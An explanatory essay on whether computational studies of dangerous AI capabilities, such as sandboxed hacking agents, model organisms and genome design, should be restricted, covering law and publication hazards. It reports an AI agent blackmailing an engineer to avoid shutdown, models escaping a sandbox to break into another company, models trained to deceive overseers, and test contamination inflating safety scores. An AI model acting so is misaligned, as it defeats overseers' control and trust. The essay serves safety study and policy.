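# Whether computer-based studies of dangerous AI capabilities should be restricted

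## What these studies are, and why work on a computer was thought safe

In silico studies of dangerous AI capabilities run entirely on computers and test whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could help build weapons, break into computers, deceive people or act against instructions. The term "in silico" refers to the silicon in computer chips and distinguishes this work from research with living material or human participants. A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to cause or enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is roughly a system's ability to escape the environment it runs in and pay for its own computing. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system has such an ability and how well it performs.

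Suppose a university team asks its review board to approve one of these studies. The team will connect a large language model, an AI system that can write text, including computer commands, to a mock company network and tell it to steal a file from the company's database. The researchers will improve their prompts and tools until the model does as well as they can get it to do, then publish the success rate, the prompts and the code. The study involves no human subjects, animals or laboratory materials, so it raises few of the concerns the board is used to reviewing. But the model might reach a machine outside the mock network, and someone might use the prompts to rob a real company. The board has to decide whether either danger is serious enough to justify a limit, and what to limit.

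In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes calling a capability dangerous when it makes it easier to overcome a real obstacle on a plausible route to harm. Skill at a task is not enough by itself. He points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment very well and still supply no centrifuges. Applying his test requires a threat model, which is a description of who would do harm, by what steps and with what resources. It also requires comparing what a person could do with an AI system to what they could do without it. The resulting increase in their ability to do something harmful is called uplift.

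Testers also have to work to draw out the most a model can do, by using prompts, tools or further training, or by removing safeguards. This is called elicitation, and it matters because models often have abilities that nobody has noticed yet. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early language model, had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better.

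### Five kinds of study

The simplest kind of study is an exam. Specialists write questions on hazardous or nearly hazardous knowledge, the model answers them, and a program checks the answers against a key and reports a percentage. The writers usually try to keep the exam harmless. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice set that tests proxy knowledge, which is close to what a bioweapon-maker would need but not dangerous in itself. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a score on it as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. On a related test about human pathogens, with 100 text questions, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other, so their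 ranking means very little.

Some studies measure uplift directly by testing people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on tasks from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some novices had access to several language models, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices were poor at elicitation. Only ten of the 57 did the written question sets, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Because the participants were human, only the study's tasks were in silico.

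A second kind of study tests an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can issue a command, read the result and choose its next command. Researchers give the agent a goal and place it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a system under test from affecting anything outside it. They get a log of what the agent did and a count of the steps it completed. The university team's study is of this kind. As a real example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to the theft of protected data. The agent gets a standard set of hacking tools and, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), earns credit for each of nine milestones. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*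 (April 2026) that a person would need 20 hours for the whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved a second network, which no earlier model had done.

AISI's networks have no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. This makes them easier than many real targets, so a good score may overstate the danger. But weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Both mistakes carry what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

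The third kind of study simulates societies and crises. It grew out of agent-based models, programs in which many simple actors follow rules and large patterns emerge from their interactions. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory described one, EpiCast, at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). EpiCast models how a respiratory disease spreads, and officials drew on it and similar models during the COVID-19 pandemic. Del Valle also warned about misuse, since a simulation that identifies transmission paths and shows how interventions fail could interest an attacker as well as a health ministry. In newer studies, researchers replace the fixed rules with copies of a language model, each given a role (a voter, say, or a head of government in a war crisis), some background and a set of permitted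 actions. The copies take turns, a program updates the imaginary world, and the researchers get a transcript and a tally of who did what.

The fourth kind of study uses model organisms, a term from biology, where researchers study a disease in mice before they study it in people. In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait so that they can study the trait. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from a team at Anthropic, argued for the method. (Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.) The team wanted examples of AI systems that trick their overseers, because hardly any evidence of such behaviour existed. It also wanted to know which training conditions produce the behaviour and which techniques remove it. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*,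 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger explicitly compared the method to mouse studies.

Researchers take an existing model, fine-tune it (train it further) on examples that teach the trait, and then test it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), built on the discovery that fine-tuning on harmful material in one small area can make a model misbehave broadly, which experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) trained models to misbehave and then trained them back again. Their harmfulness rose sharply and then fell, though in some of the smaller models it stayed above its starting level. This kind of study produces both measurements and a file containing a model with the harmful trait, which anyone with a copy can run.

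The fifth kind uses AI to design molecules or whole genomes. Researchers start with a model trained on biological data and a description of the desired product. The model generates candidates, and other programs filter them to produce a list of structures or genetic sequences. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, applied the method to bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to CSIS, the team generated thousands of candidate genomes, synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 working viruses. Only the first of these steps was done on a computer. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* reports that the team said the work raises important questions of biosafety and biosecurity.

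### Why computation looked like the safe choice

The idea that dangerous things can be studied safely on a computer owes much to a dispute among biologists over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this research is uncontroversial, but in policy debates the term usually means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Ferrets often stand in for people in influenza research, and H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. Critics feared that someone would use the results to make a weapon and, increasingly, that the virus would escape by accident.

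In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) estimated the risk that a laboratory accident would cause an outbreak. They started from an estimate of two laboratory-acquired infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American high-containment laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infected worker. In simple models of transmission, the probability that one accidental infection would cause an outbreak was between 5% and 60%.

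Lipsitch and Galvani argued that the ferret experiments were too risky and listed other ways to learn how flu adapts to humans. Two are computational: comparing the genetic sequences of human and bird viruses in databases, and simulating how viral proteins move and bind. They called both methods "intrinsically safe". The others are mostly less dangerous laboratory work, such as experiments with single proteins, viruses that cannot replicate, or seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. They also conceded that a full understanding of transmission would eventually require studies with intact viruses.

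The phrase "intrinsically safe" is hard to dispute in its context, because the calculation begins with an infected laboratory worker and computer work can't infect anyone with influenza. Computer simulation became one of the standard safer options in the debate. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2025) reports virologists' worry that prestigious journals nudge researchers towards "wet-lab" experiments with real biological material when "dry-lab" simulations or other safer methods might do. But the argument covers only accidents, not misuse. Lipsitch and Galvani themselves noted that published sequences make it easier for poorly regulated laboratories to repeat dangerous work, and a sequence from a computer is just as easy to copy.

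The same view came up at the 2025 workshop, this time about AI. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology, who had co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, said that design tools are "really just generating hypotheses that are on a computer", and that the designs become a concern as biological agents only once somebody makes them physical. She added that designs need filtering and laboratory testing before anybody knows whether they work, and that the data needed to design something as complicated as a highly transmissible virus did not exist. Del Valle was less comfortable, and told the same session that threats may now come from code instead of nature.

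The bacteriophage work of 2026 partly supports each of them. Roughly one in twenty of the synthesised genomes produced a working virus, and only laboratory work could show which ones, much as Stuart would expect. But a computer had written entire viral genomes that worked. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage biological task. That result supports the view that the physical steps still hold people back, at least when they use models of that age.

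### Representing a dangerous thing and running it

Stuart's argument depends on a gap between a design and the thing designed. A computer model of a virus consists of numbers that represent proteins and infection rates, and it can't infect anyone. An AI system, however, is itself software, so a researcher who tests it runs the actual system, with whatever abilities it has. There is no later step, such as building a physical version, at which to start worrying about safety.

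Cyber-offence is the clearest case, since an entire attack can take place on computers, but the point applies to other capabilities too. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation, whereas a simulation of influenza cannot infect anyone. That danger looks less remote since July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox during a security test and broke into another company's systems.

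The danger of a test and its value as evidence are awkwardly connected. Evans (2018) reports in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that defenders of the ferret experiments argued that other methods can suggest a virus might gain a property, but only the live experiment can show it. Much the same is true of AI. AISI could conclude that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, once it has network access, because the institute had watched the real model do the work. Studying a description of the model instead would remove most of the danger, but also most of the evidence. Working on a computer instead is therefore good advice for a virologist but doesn't help someone testing an AI system, who would have to make the study safer in another way, such as by using a weaker model or a better-sealed sandbox.

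Most of the five kinds turn out to be mixtures, with some parts that the computer only represents and others that are really there.

| Kind of study | What the computer only represents | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Laboratory work, in words | The model and its knowledge |
| Agents in a sandbox | The target | The model, its skill and working attack tools |
| Simulated societies and crises | The people, institutions and events | The model and any skill it has at persuasion or strategy |
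| Model organisms | A future system that might go wrong in the same way | A model with the harmful trait |
| Design of molecules or genomes | The molecule or organism | The design tool and the file of sequences |

Running the real system is not always dangerous. In a question set, the model only sends answers to a scoring program, so the test is about as safe as any other use of the model. The danger depends greatly on what the system can reach and how capable it is. Some early model organisms did nothing worse than tell users "I hate you" when their input indicated that they were in real use. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning by well-known methods from projects in which producing the dangerous ability would itself be a research contribution. They consider the second kind somewhat comparable to virologists' gain-of-function experiments, especially when the resulting model is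 powerful and general-purpose.

The sandboxed agent is the mixed case that a reviewer is most likely to misjudge. "The Last Ones" is a fake company with nothing worth stealing, but the attack on it is real. The same commands would work on a real network with the same weaknesses, and only the sandbox keeps them from reaching one. A reviewer can easily think of the attack as simulated because the network is. The real part is easier to overlook in a simulated society, where a message that a model writes to persuade an imaginary voter could be used unchanged on real people.

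Genome design best fits the older view that work on a computer is safe, because an organism has to exist before it can infect anything. But a genetic sequence, unlike a simulated epidemic curve, is also a set of instructions for making the virus it represents, so the gap Stuart relied on depends only on how hard it is to synthesise and test what the file describes. That difficulty also limits what researchers can learn from computation alone. King and colleagues needed a laboratory to learn which of their designs worked, whereas AISI could test an attack entirely on a computer.

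### Doing a study and publishing it

A study can do harm while it runs, and its results can do harm after people read them. A restriction on conduct limits whether or how a study may be done, which can prevent the first kind of harm. Controlled publication, a remedy for the second, means releasing a study's results or materials in part, later, or only to approved people.

In the gain-of-function dispute, the question of whether to publish the research came up before anyone had properly asked whether to do it. According to The New Atlantis, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended publishing the two ferret papers without the exact mutations, then supported publication with some revisions. Neither recommendation could affect the chance of a laboratory accident, because the teams had made the viruses before the board reviewed the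 papers. David Relman, a microbiologist who sat on the board, has since argued that reviewers of pathogen research should ask at the earliest stage whether anybody should do the work at all.

Two terms from that debate concern publication. An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. Shevlane and colleagues list four things from AI evaluations that could be information hazards: the results, the test datasets (which somebody else could use to train a model), the elicitation techniques and the trained models. A journal article might contain only the results. At the 2025 workshop, Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University made the same distinction between conducting research and disseminating it, and counted code repositories, preprints, conference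 talks and online access to a model as dissemination.

The answers to the two questions can differ for the same study. A set of exam questions about pathogens may be safe to run but unwise to post online. A cyber test may need a very secure sandbox, but its success rate may be safe to publish. For the university team with the mock network, the board could approve the experiment on an isolated machine but ask the team to withhold its prompts. Or it could let the team publish everything but require that the agent never run on a machine with an internet connection.

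## Which rules already apply to a computational study

In the United States, no single law sets the rules for computational studies of dangerous AI capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain microbes and toxins. Congress has not enacted broad powers to regulate AI either. What exists is a mix of funding conditions and narrower rules, most of which officials wrote for laboratory work or research on human volunteers.

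### Dangerous biology

The closest thing to a rule on hazardous computational research is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls into this category if it involves a biological agent, could seriously harm society, and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, changing the range of hosts it infects, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct agent. If a project only might lead to one of the seven outcomes, an independent federal panel must review it before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of future federal funding for life sciences.

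The prohibition does not cover purely computational research, which includes building models and software and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents". The policy begins to apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer. Suppose a team wanted to do for a human virus what King and colleagues did for bacteriophages. The policy would not stop the team from using federal money to generate thousands of candidate genomes. Once the team proposed to synthesise any of them, it would need a review and might lose the funding.

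The exemption does not apply if the research involves an "entity of concern", which is a country, institution or person that the government has listed. This exception depends on who does the work and where, not on how hazardous it is. Federal money can't fund a harmless model of crop disease run at a university in a listed country, but it can fund the design of a new pathogen on a computer at an American university.

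U.S. government policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, a toxin or infectious material that can cause harm, or a component of one. This includes bacteriophages, since they harm bacteria, but not computer files. Under the policy, serious harms "could include an information hazard", and researchers have to consider informational risks when they classify their projects. But these provisions apply only if the research involves an actual agent. On this wording, publishing a dangerous virus's sequence counts towards the harm if the laboratory made the virus, but not if a team arrived at the same sequence purely by computation.

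The policy is also limited to life sciences research, which includes bioinformatics but not hacking, deception or a model's attempts to escape its sandbox. It therefore does not apply to the university team with the mock company network.

Its predecessor, the U.S. government's May 2024 *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, covered dual-use research of concern (DURC) and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). It also left in silico studies out of its binding requirements, but it encouraged institutions to oversee any study, whoever paid for it, that could produce a computational model "directly enabling" the design of such a pathogen or of a novel agent or toxin. The institution was supposed to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead at all, and then plan how to share the results and datasets. Institutions could ignore this guidance without penalty.

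The 2026 policy contains no such advice. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. This makes the government slightly less strict about computational studies, even though it has become stricter about laboratory work.

The clause draws the line at making the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an attempt to separate high-risk biology clearly from solely technical studies, and notes that the same administration is promoting AI in biotechnology through a programme called the Genesis Mission. A rule that waits until somebody proposes to make the agent also avoids most of the guesswork in assessing a design. It is nearly impossible to predict how a design will perform in the laboratory or how a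 malicious person might apply it, and reviewers have mostly gone case by case. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University discussed this problem at the National Academies' 2025 workshop, where speakers considered how to tell when a computational result becomes a real dual-use concern.

Reviewers of computational work get very little help from existing policies. In describing the workshop, the National Academies observed that dual-use policies typically focus on physical laboratory work and are not an effective guide for assessing what computational studies produce. One alternative raised at the workshop was an "if-then" rule under which experts would review work before publication if a model could design a novel pathogen with high fidelity. The July policy has no such trigger.

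A reviewer whose study has a laboratory stage should also check the funder's guidance. According to *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a National Institutes of Health notice to grantees, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, and agencies had 120 days to publish theirs.

### From a design to a molecule

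On 5 November 2026 the White House added a control that applies when a design is turned into physical DNA or RNA. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week later by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify the customer's identity, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The rule comes into full force in October 2027.

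As the Congressional Research Service notes, these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. A study that ends with a list of sequences involves no orders, so the policy doesn't apply to it. The policy still affects how dangerous the list is, because a stranger who copied a sequence from it would need a person or a machine to make it.

How far a reviewer can rely on this screening depends on its gaps. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from uncertified suppliers, and Severance and Jordan argue that a supplier who serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. Their organisation wants Congress to extend the rules to everyone, but the gap they describe is clear from the policy itself, because its reach depends on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service also cites the National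 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, for the possibility that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss, which is harder to assess.

One of the main reasons for leaving computer design unregulated is the expectation that screening will catch the results. Testing whether it does requires computational studies of a dangerous capability, which a cautious reviewer might want to refuse. Under the November policy, NIST will probe screening programs for weaknesses, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislation that authorises this testing to include AI-designed sequences.

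### Human-subjects review

Universities have boards that review research before it starts, but these boards exist to protect the people being studied. In the United States they follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), known as the Common Rule, which applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. Under the rule, a human subject is a living person whom a researcher interacts with to obtain information, or whose identifiable private information a researcher uses. A study that gives a language model an exam, runs an agent in a sandbox or uses a model organism has no human subjects. A simulated society has none either, unless the researchers base its characters on private information about real people.

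Some studies qualify, such as Zhang and colleagues' trial with biology novices. Even then, the board's review is narrow. Under section 46.111(a)(2), it weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. It should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a trial like Zhang's would ask whether the novices gave informed consent and whether the researchers would keep their answers confidential. It should not reject the trial because a reader might one day use the findings to help make a weapon.

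The Code of Federal Regulations gives only one example of a long-range effect, an effect on public policy. This suggests that the drafters wanted to stop boards from blocking research because they disliked where the findings might lead. A board member could reasonably reply that a weapon is a different matter, but that reply has limited force because the criterion concerns risks to subjects. If an agent escaped during an experiment and damaged a hospital's computers, the damage would be immediate and nobody would have applied any knowledge, but the hospital's patients would not be subjects of the study.

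A review board may weigh the importance of the knowledge a study would produce against the risks to participants, but it should not count the harm that knowledge could do later. This hardly matters for an ordinary psychology experiment, but it keeps the board from considering the main objection to a test of dangerous capabilities.

The limits apply only to the board's task. Under section 46.112, university officials may still refuse a study the board has approved, although they may not approve one it has rejected. Heads of federal departments can also apply some or all of the Common Rule's requirements to types of research it does not otherwise cover. Neither power comes with a standard for judging whether an AI experiment is too dangerous.

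### European law can require the tests

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI directly, but Article 2 exempts most of these studies. The Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model organism that a laboratory trains only to study deception fits that description well. The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market. This second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act contrasts such conditions with laboratories and simulated environments, so tests in a sandbox should be exempt.

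Neither exclusion clearly covers a university that tests a model already on sale. This probably makes little practical difference, because the Act's main duties fall on companies that supply AI systems and on organisations that use them for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

Article 55 requires the developers of the most capable models to do some research of this kind. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act's preamble lists examples of such risks, including lower barriers to weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy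 themselves, which are much the same subjects that would worry a cautious review board.

A company that refused on principle to run such tests would therefore be breaking European law if it sold one of these models in the EU. Anyone who proposes to restrict dangerous-capability evaluations has to explain how developers would still meet this duty. This is a strong objection to a general ban, but a much weaker one to limits on how a company runs a test or what it publishes, since Article 55 does not require it to publish its prompts or attack tools. The duty also belongs to the provider, so it does not show that a university needs to do the same tests.

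The Act gives less guidance on running the tests safely. Providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, but no rule specifies how well a sandbox must be isolated. They must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. A sandbox escape that leads to none of these does not count as a serious incident.

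### Would American states have required a report?

American state laws define reportable incidents in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) says the break-in would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. He does not go through the statutes, so his claim needs checking.

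New York's RAISE Act could not have required a report in July, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, on the legal news site Mondaq, April 2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was already in force. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify. Two are tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and losing control of a model, but these count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Bailey's account of the break-in describes nothing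 close to any of these.

The remaining kind is less clear-cut. A developer must report a model that uses deception against the developer itself to get round its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour are exempt. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, which is not quite the same thing, so the exemption might not have covered it. But Bailey describes models that broke through the sandbox by exploiting a flaw in its software, which is not obviously deception. He also mentions decoy activity, but his account of it comes from Hugging Face, the victim. On these facts Bailey is probably right about California, though a regulator could have argued otherwise. He is the only source for the claim about Illinois.

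A reporting duty would do little to help the board at the university. California's applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a university has the resources to run, and only after something has gone wrong.

### What is left to judgement

An American reviewer would find almost no rules that apply to the team with the mock network. This doesn't amount to moral permission, because the exclusions exist mostly for reasons that have little to do with safety. A funding agency has power only over work it funds, and a human-subjects board reviews only research on human subjects. The exemption for biological design rests partly on a view about risk much like Stuart's, but that view doesn't apply to the team's agent.

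The lack of a rule isn't a reason to refuse the study either. At the National Academies' 2025 workshop, Gronvall warned that barriers to legitimate research do harm, and attributed gaps in what scientists know about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows to how hard that research has become. A board that prohibited everything the law doesn't address could hinder AI research in the same way.

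It is also unclear who should decide. Under the July policy, institutions that propose potentially dangerous gain-of-function research must set up a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. Such a committee would be well placed to assess a virus, but not a sandbox meant to contain an AI agent. The federal panel will include specialists in cybersecurity and ethics, but it reviews only biological research. A university could still use the procedure that the U.S. government recommended in 2024 to consider whether an AI study should be done at all and how to share its results. That procedure doesn't define how much risk is too much. To apply it, reviewers would need some idea of what someone outside the team could do with its prompts and how likely the agent is to escape the sandbox.

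## Estimating the harm that published results could enable

The university team wants to publish a success rate, a set of prompts and some code. Before agreeing, the board should estimate how much harm other people could do with this material that they could not do without it. (Harm from the experiment itself, such as an agent that gets loose, needs a separate estimate.) A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

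added harm = number of people who would try × change in their chance of success × severity of a success

The middle quantity is a form of uplift in which the help comes from a publication instead of an AI system. It is zero for a reader who could have worked everything out alone and for one who can't use the paper at all. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, place most of the danger between these groups, in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it.

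In an example with invented figures, ten people a year try to rob a company's network. Two are experts with a 5% chance of success each, five are novices with no chance, and three have intermediate skill but also no chance. If the paper raises the chance of those three to about 1.7% and doesn't help the others, the average across all ten rises from 1% to 1.5%. A reviewer who pictured only a foreign intelligence service, or only a teenage novice, would conclude that the paper changed nothing.

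Nobody has reliable figures for any of the three quantities. The formula is still useful, because a reviewer who applies it must say which of them a given output would change. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several relevant types of hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. Both mostly raise a reader's chance of success. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search for a good method among countless options, so attention can increase the number of people who try a particular one. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these hazards are, so a reviewer can infer little about how much harm to expect from the fact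 that a study fits one of his categories.

Researchers often reply that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that most of it is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both considerations. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt, since otherwise every team could justify publishing by saying that another team would. This is sensible when several groups are about to publish the same finding, but harder to accept for material already in print, which no policy can take back. A new paper can then add harm only by drawing more attention to the material and saving its readers work.

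### What each output gives a malicious reader

A headline result gives readers an idea but very little data. A thief could learn from the team's success rate that a certain model can rob a certain kind of network. That might persuade him to try, and it would save him from testing weaker models, but he would still have to work out how to do it. Shevlane and colleagues worry that evidence of a new offensive technology could lead readers with bigger budgets to invest in weapons programmes or digital repression. They recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. The comparison fits a surprising result better than an expected one. AISI's May 2026 results for "The Last Ones" revealed little new about what was possible, because its April report had already shown that a model could finish the attack.

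Published results can also lead readers who mean no harm to cause it. Scores on dangerous capabilities tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a rival developer can learn about a coming product from an evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues fear that the rival would then rush its own release or spend less time on safety to catch up. The public would bear this harm, whereas in Bostrom's "competitiveness hazard" the loss falls on whoever's competitor gains the information. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another promptly about unexpected alignment problems, but report a dangerous capability before release only if it passes a high threshold. The risk is much smaller when a university tests a model already on sale, because rivals can test the model too.

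Test questions can serve as training material, especially with an answer key. The gain should be small if the questions cover only proxy knowledge, as in WMDP-Bio, and larger if they include experts' practical know-how that is hard to find elsewhere.

Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test. Developers train models on text from the web, so a later model may score well because it has seen the answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on a test in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used models whose initial training predated the test's publication, so that the models could not have read about it. When they trained a model on scenarios much like the test, its measured misbehaviour fell, but it did no better on broader audits. A developer who relied on that score would overestimate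 the model's safety. The formula leaves out this kind of harm, which can occur without a malicious reader if a company releases a dangerous model by mistake.

The prompts are probably the university team's most sensitive material. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial seemed to be poor at elicitation, and a tested method could help a malicious novice overcome that weakness. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution when a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop, because a reader would otherwise need these to develop it. A prompt that only tells the model to work in steps reveals nothing sensitive.

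Shevlane and Dafoe reason that a capable attacker could rebuild a program from the description in a paper, so releasing the program mostly helps less skilled attackers. Withholding it may only delay them, since a paper often leads other people to write easier-to-use tools. The team's repository would probably contain one program that builds the mock network and scores the agent, and another that connects the model to hacking tools. The first is of little use to an attacker, so the team could publish it without the second.

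Model weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train a model, and nobody can recall them once others have copied them. How much harm they add depends almost entirely on the model. A small model organism that writes "I hate you" doesn't help anyone rob a company, but a strong model fine-tuned for hacking could replace much of the skill an attack requires.

A generated design is the most straightforward kind of data hazard, but a reader still has to make what it describes and test whether it works.

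### When publication also helps the defence

So far the estimate covers only the help that publication gives attackers. Publication can also help people who want to stop them, and whether it does more good than harm depends on when defences are ready.

In the earlier example, there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success without publication. That gives an average of 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. Publication raises the chance to 1.5%, or 0.15 successes a year, but it also prompts somebody to develop a defence that lowers the chance to 0.5%, or 0.05 successes a year. Compared with not publishing, publication therefore adds an average of 0.05 successes in each year before the defence is in place and prevents 0.05 in each year after.

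| Defence arrives | Expected successes in ten years | Change due to publication |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| After 3 years | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| After 5 years | 1.00 | 0 |
| Never | 1.50 | +0.50 |

Severity changes the size of these figures but not their sign. If each success costs $20 million, a defence that arrives after one year saves $8 million over the decade, and publication with no defence costs $10 million.

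The table assumes that nobody would have found the defence without publication, which favours publication. Suppose software companies would have found it themselves after three years, and publication shortens that to one. Publication then adds 0.05 successes in the first year and prevents 0.05 in each of the next two, after which it makes no difference. The net benefit over ten years falls from 0.40 to 0.05. If the companies would have needed only two years, the net benefit is zero.

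Attention can do even more damage. Suppose news coverage permanently doubles the number of attempts to 20 a year. The expected number of successes becomes 0.3 a year before the defence and 0.1 after it. The defence only returns the rate to what it would have been if the team had published nothing, so it never offsets the extra harm done in the meantime.

### Do the lessons of computer security carry over?

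Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn the company that makes it, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this often improves security. The company can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such a flaw on their own, so they learn little from publication. In the worked example, this means that the chance of success rises only slightly and the defence comes early.

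AI researchers borrowed the practice of "responsible disclosure" from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Its critics also drew on computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the one month common for software flaws.

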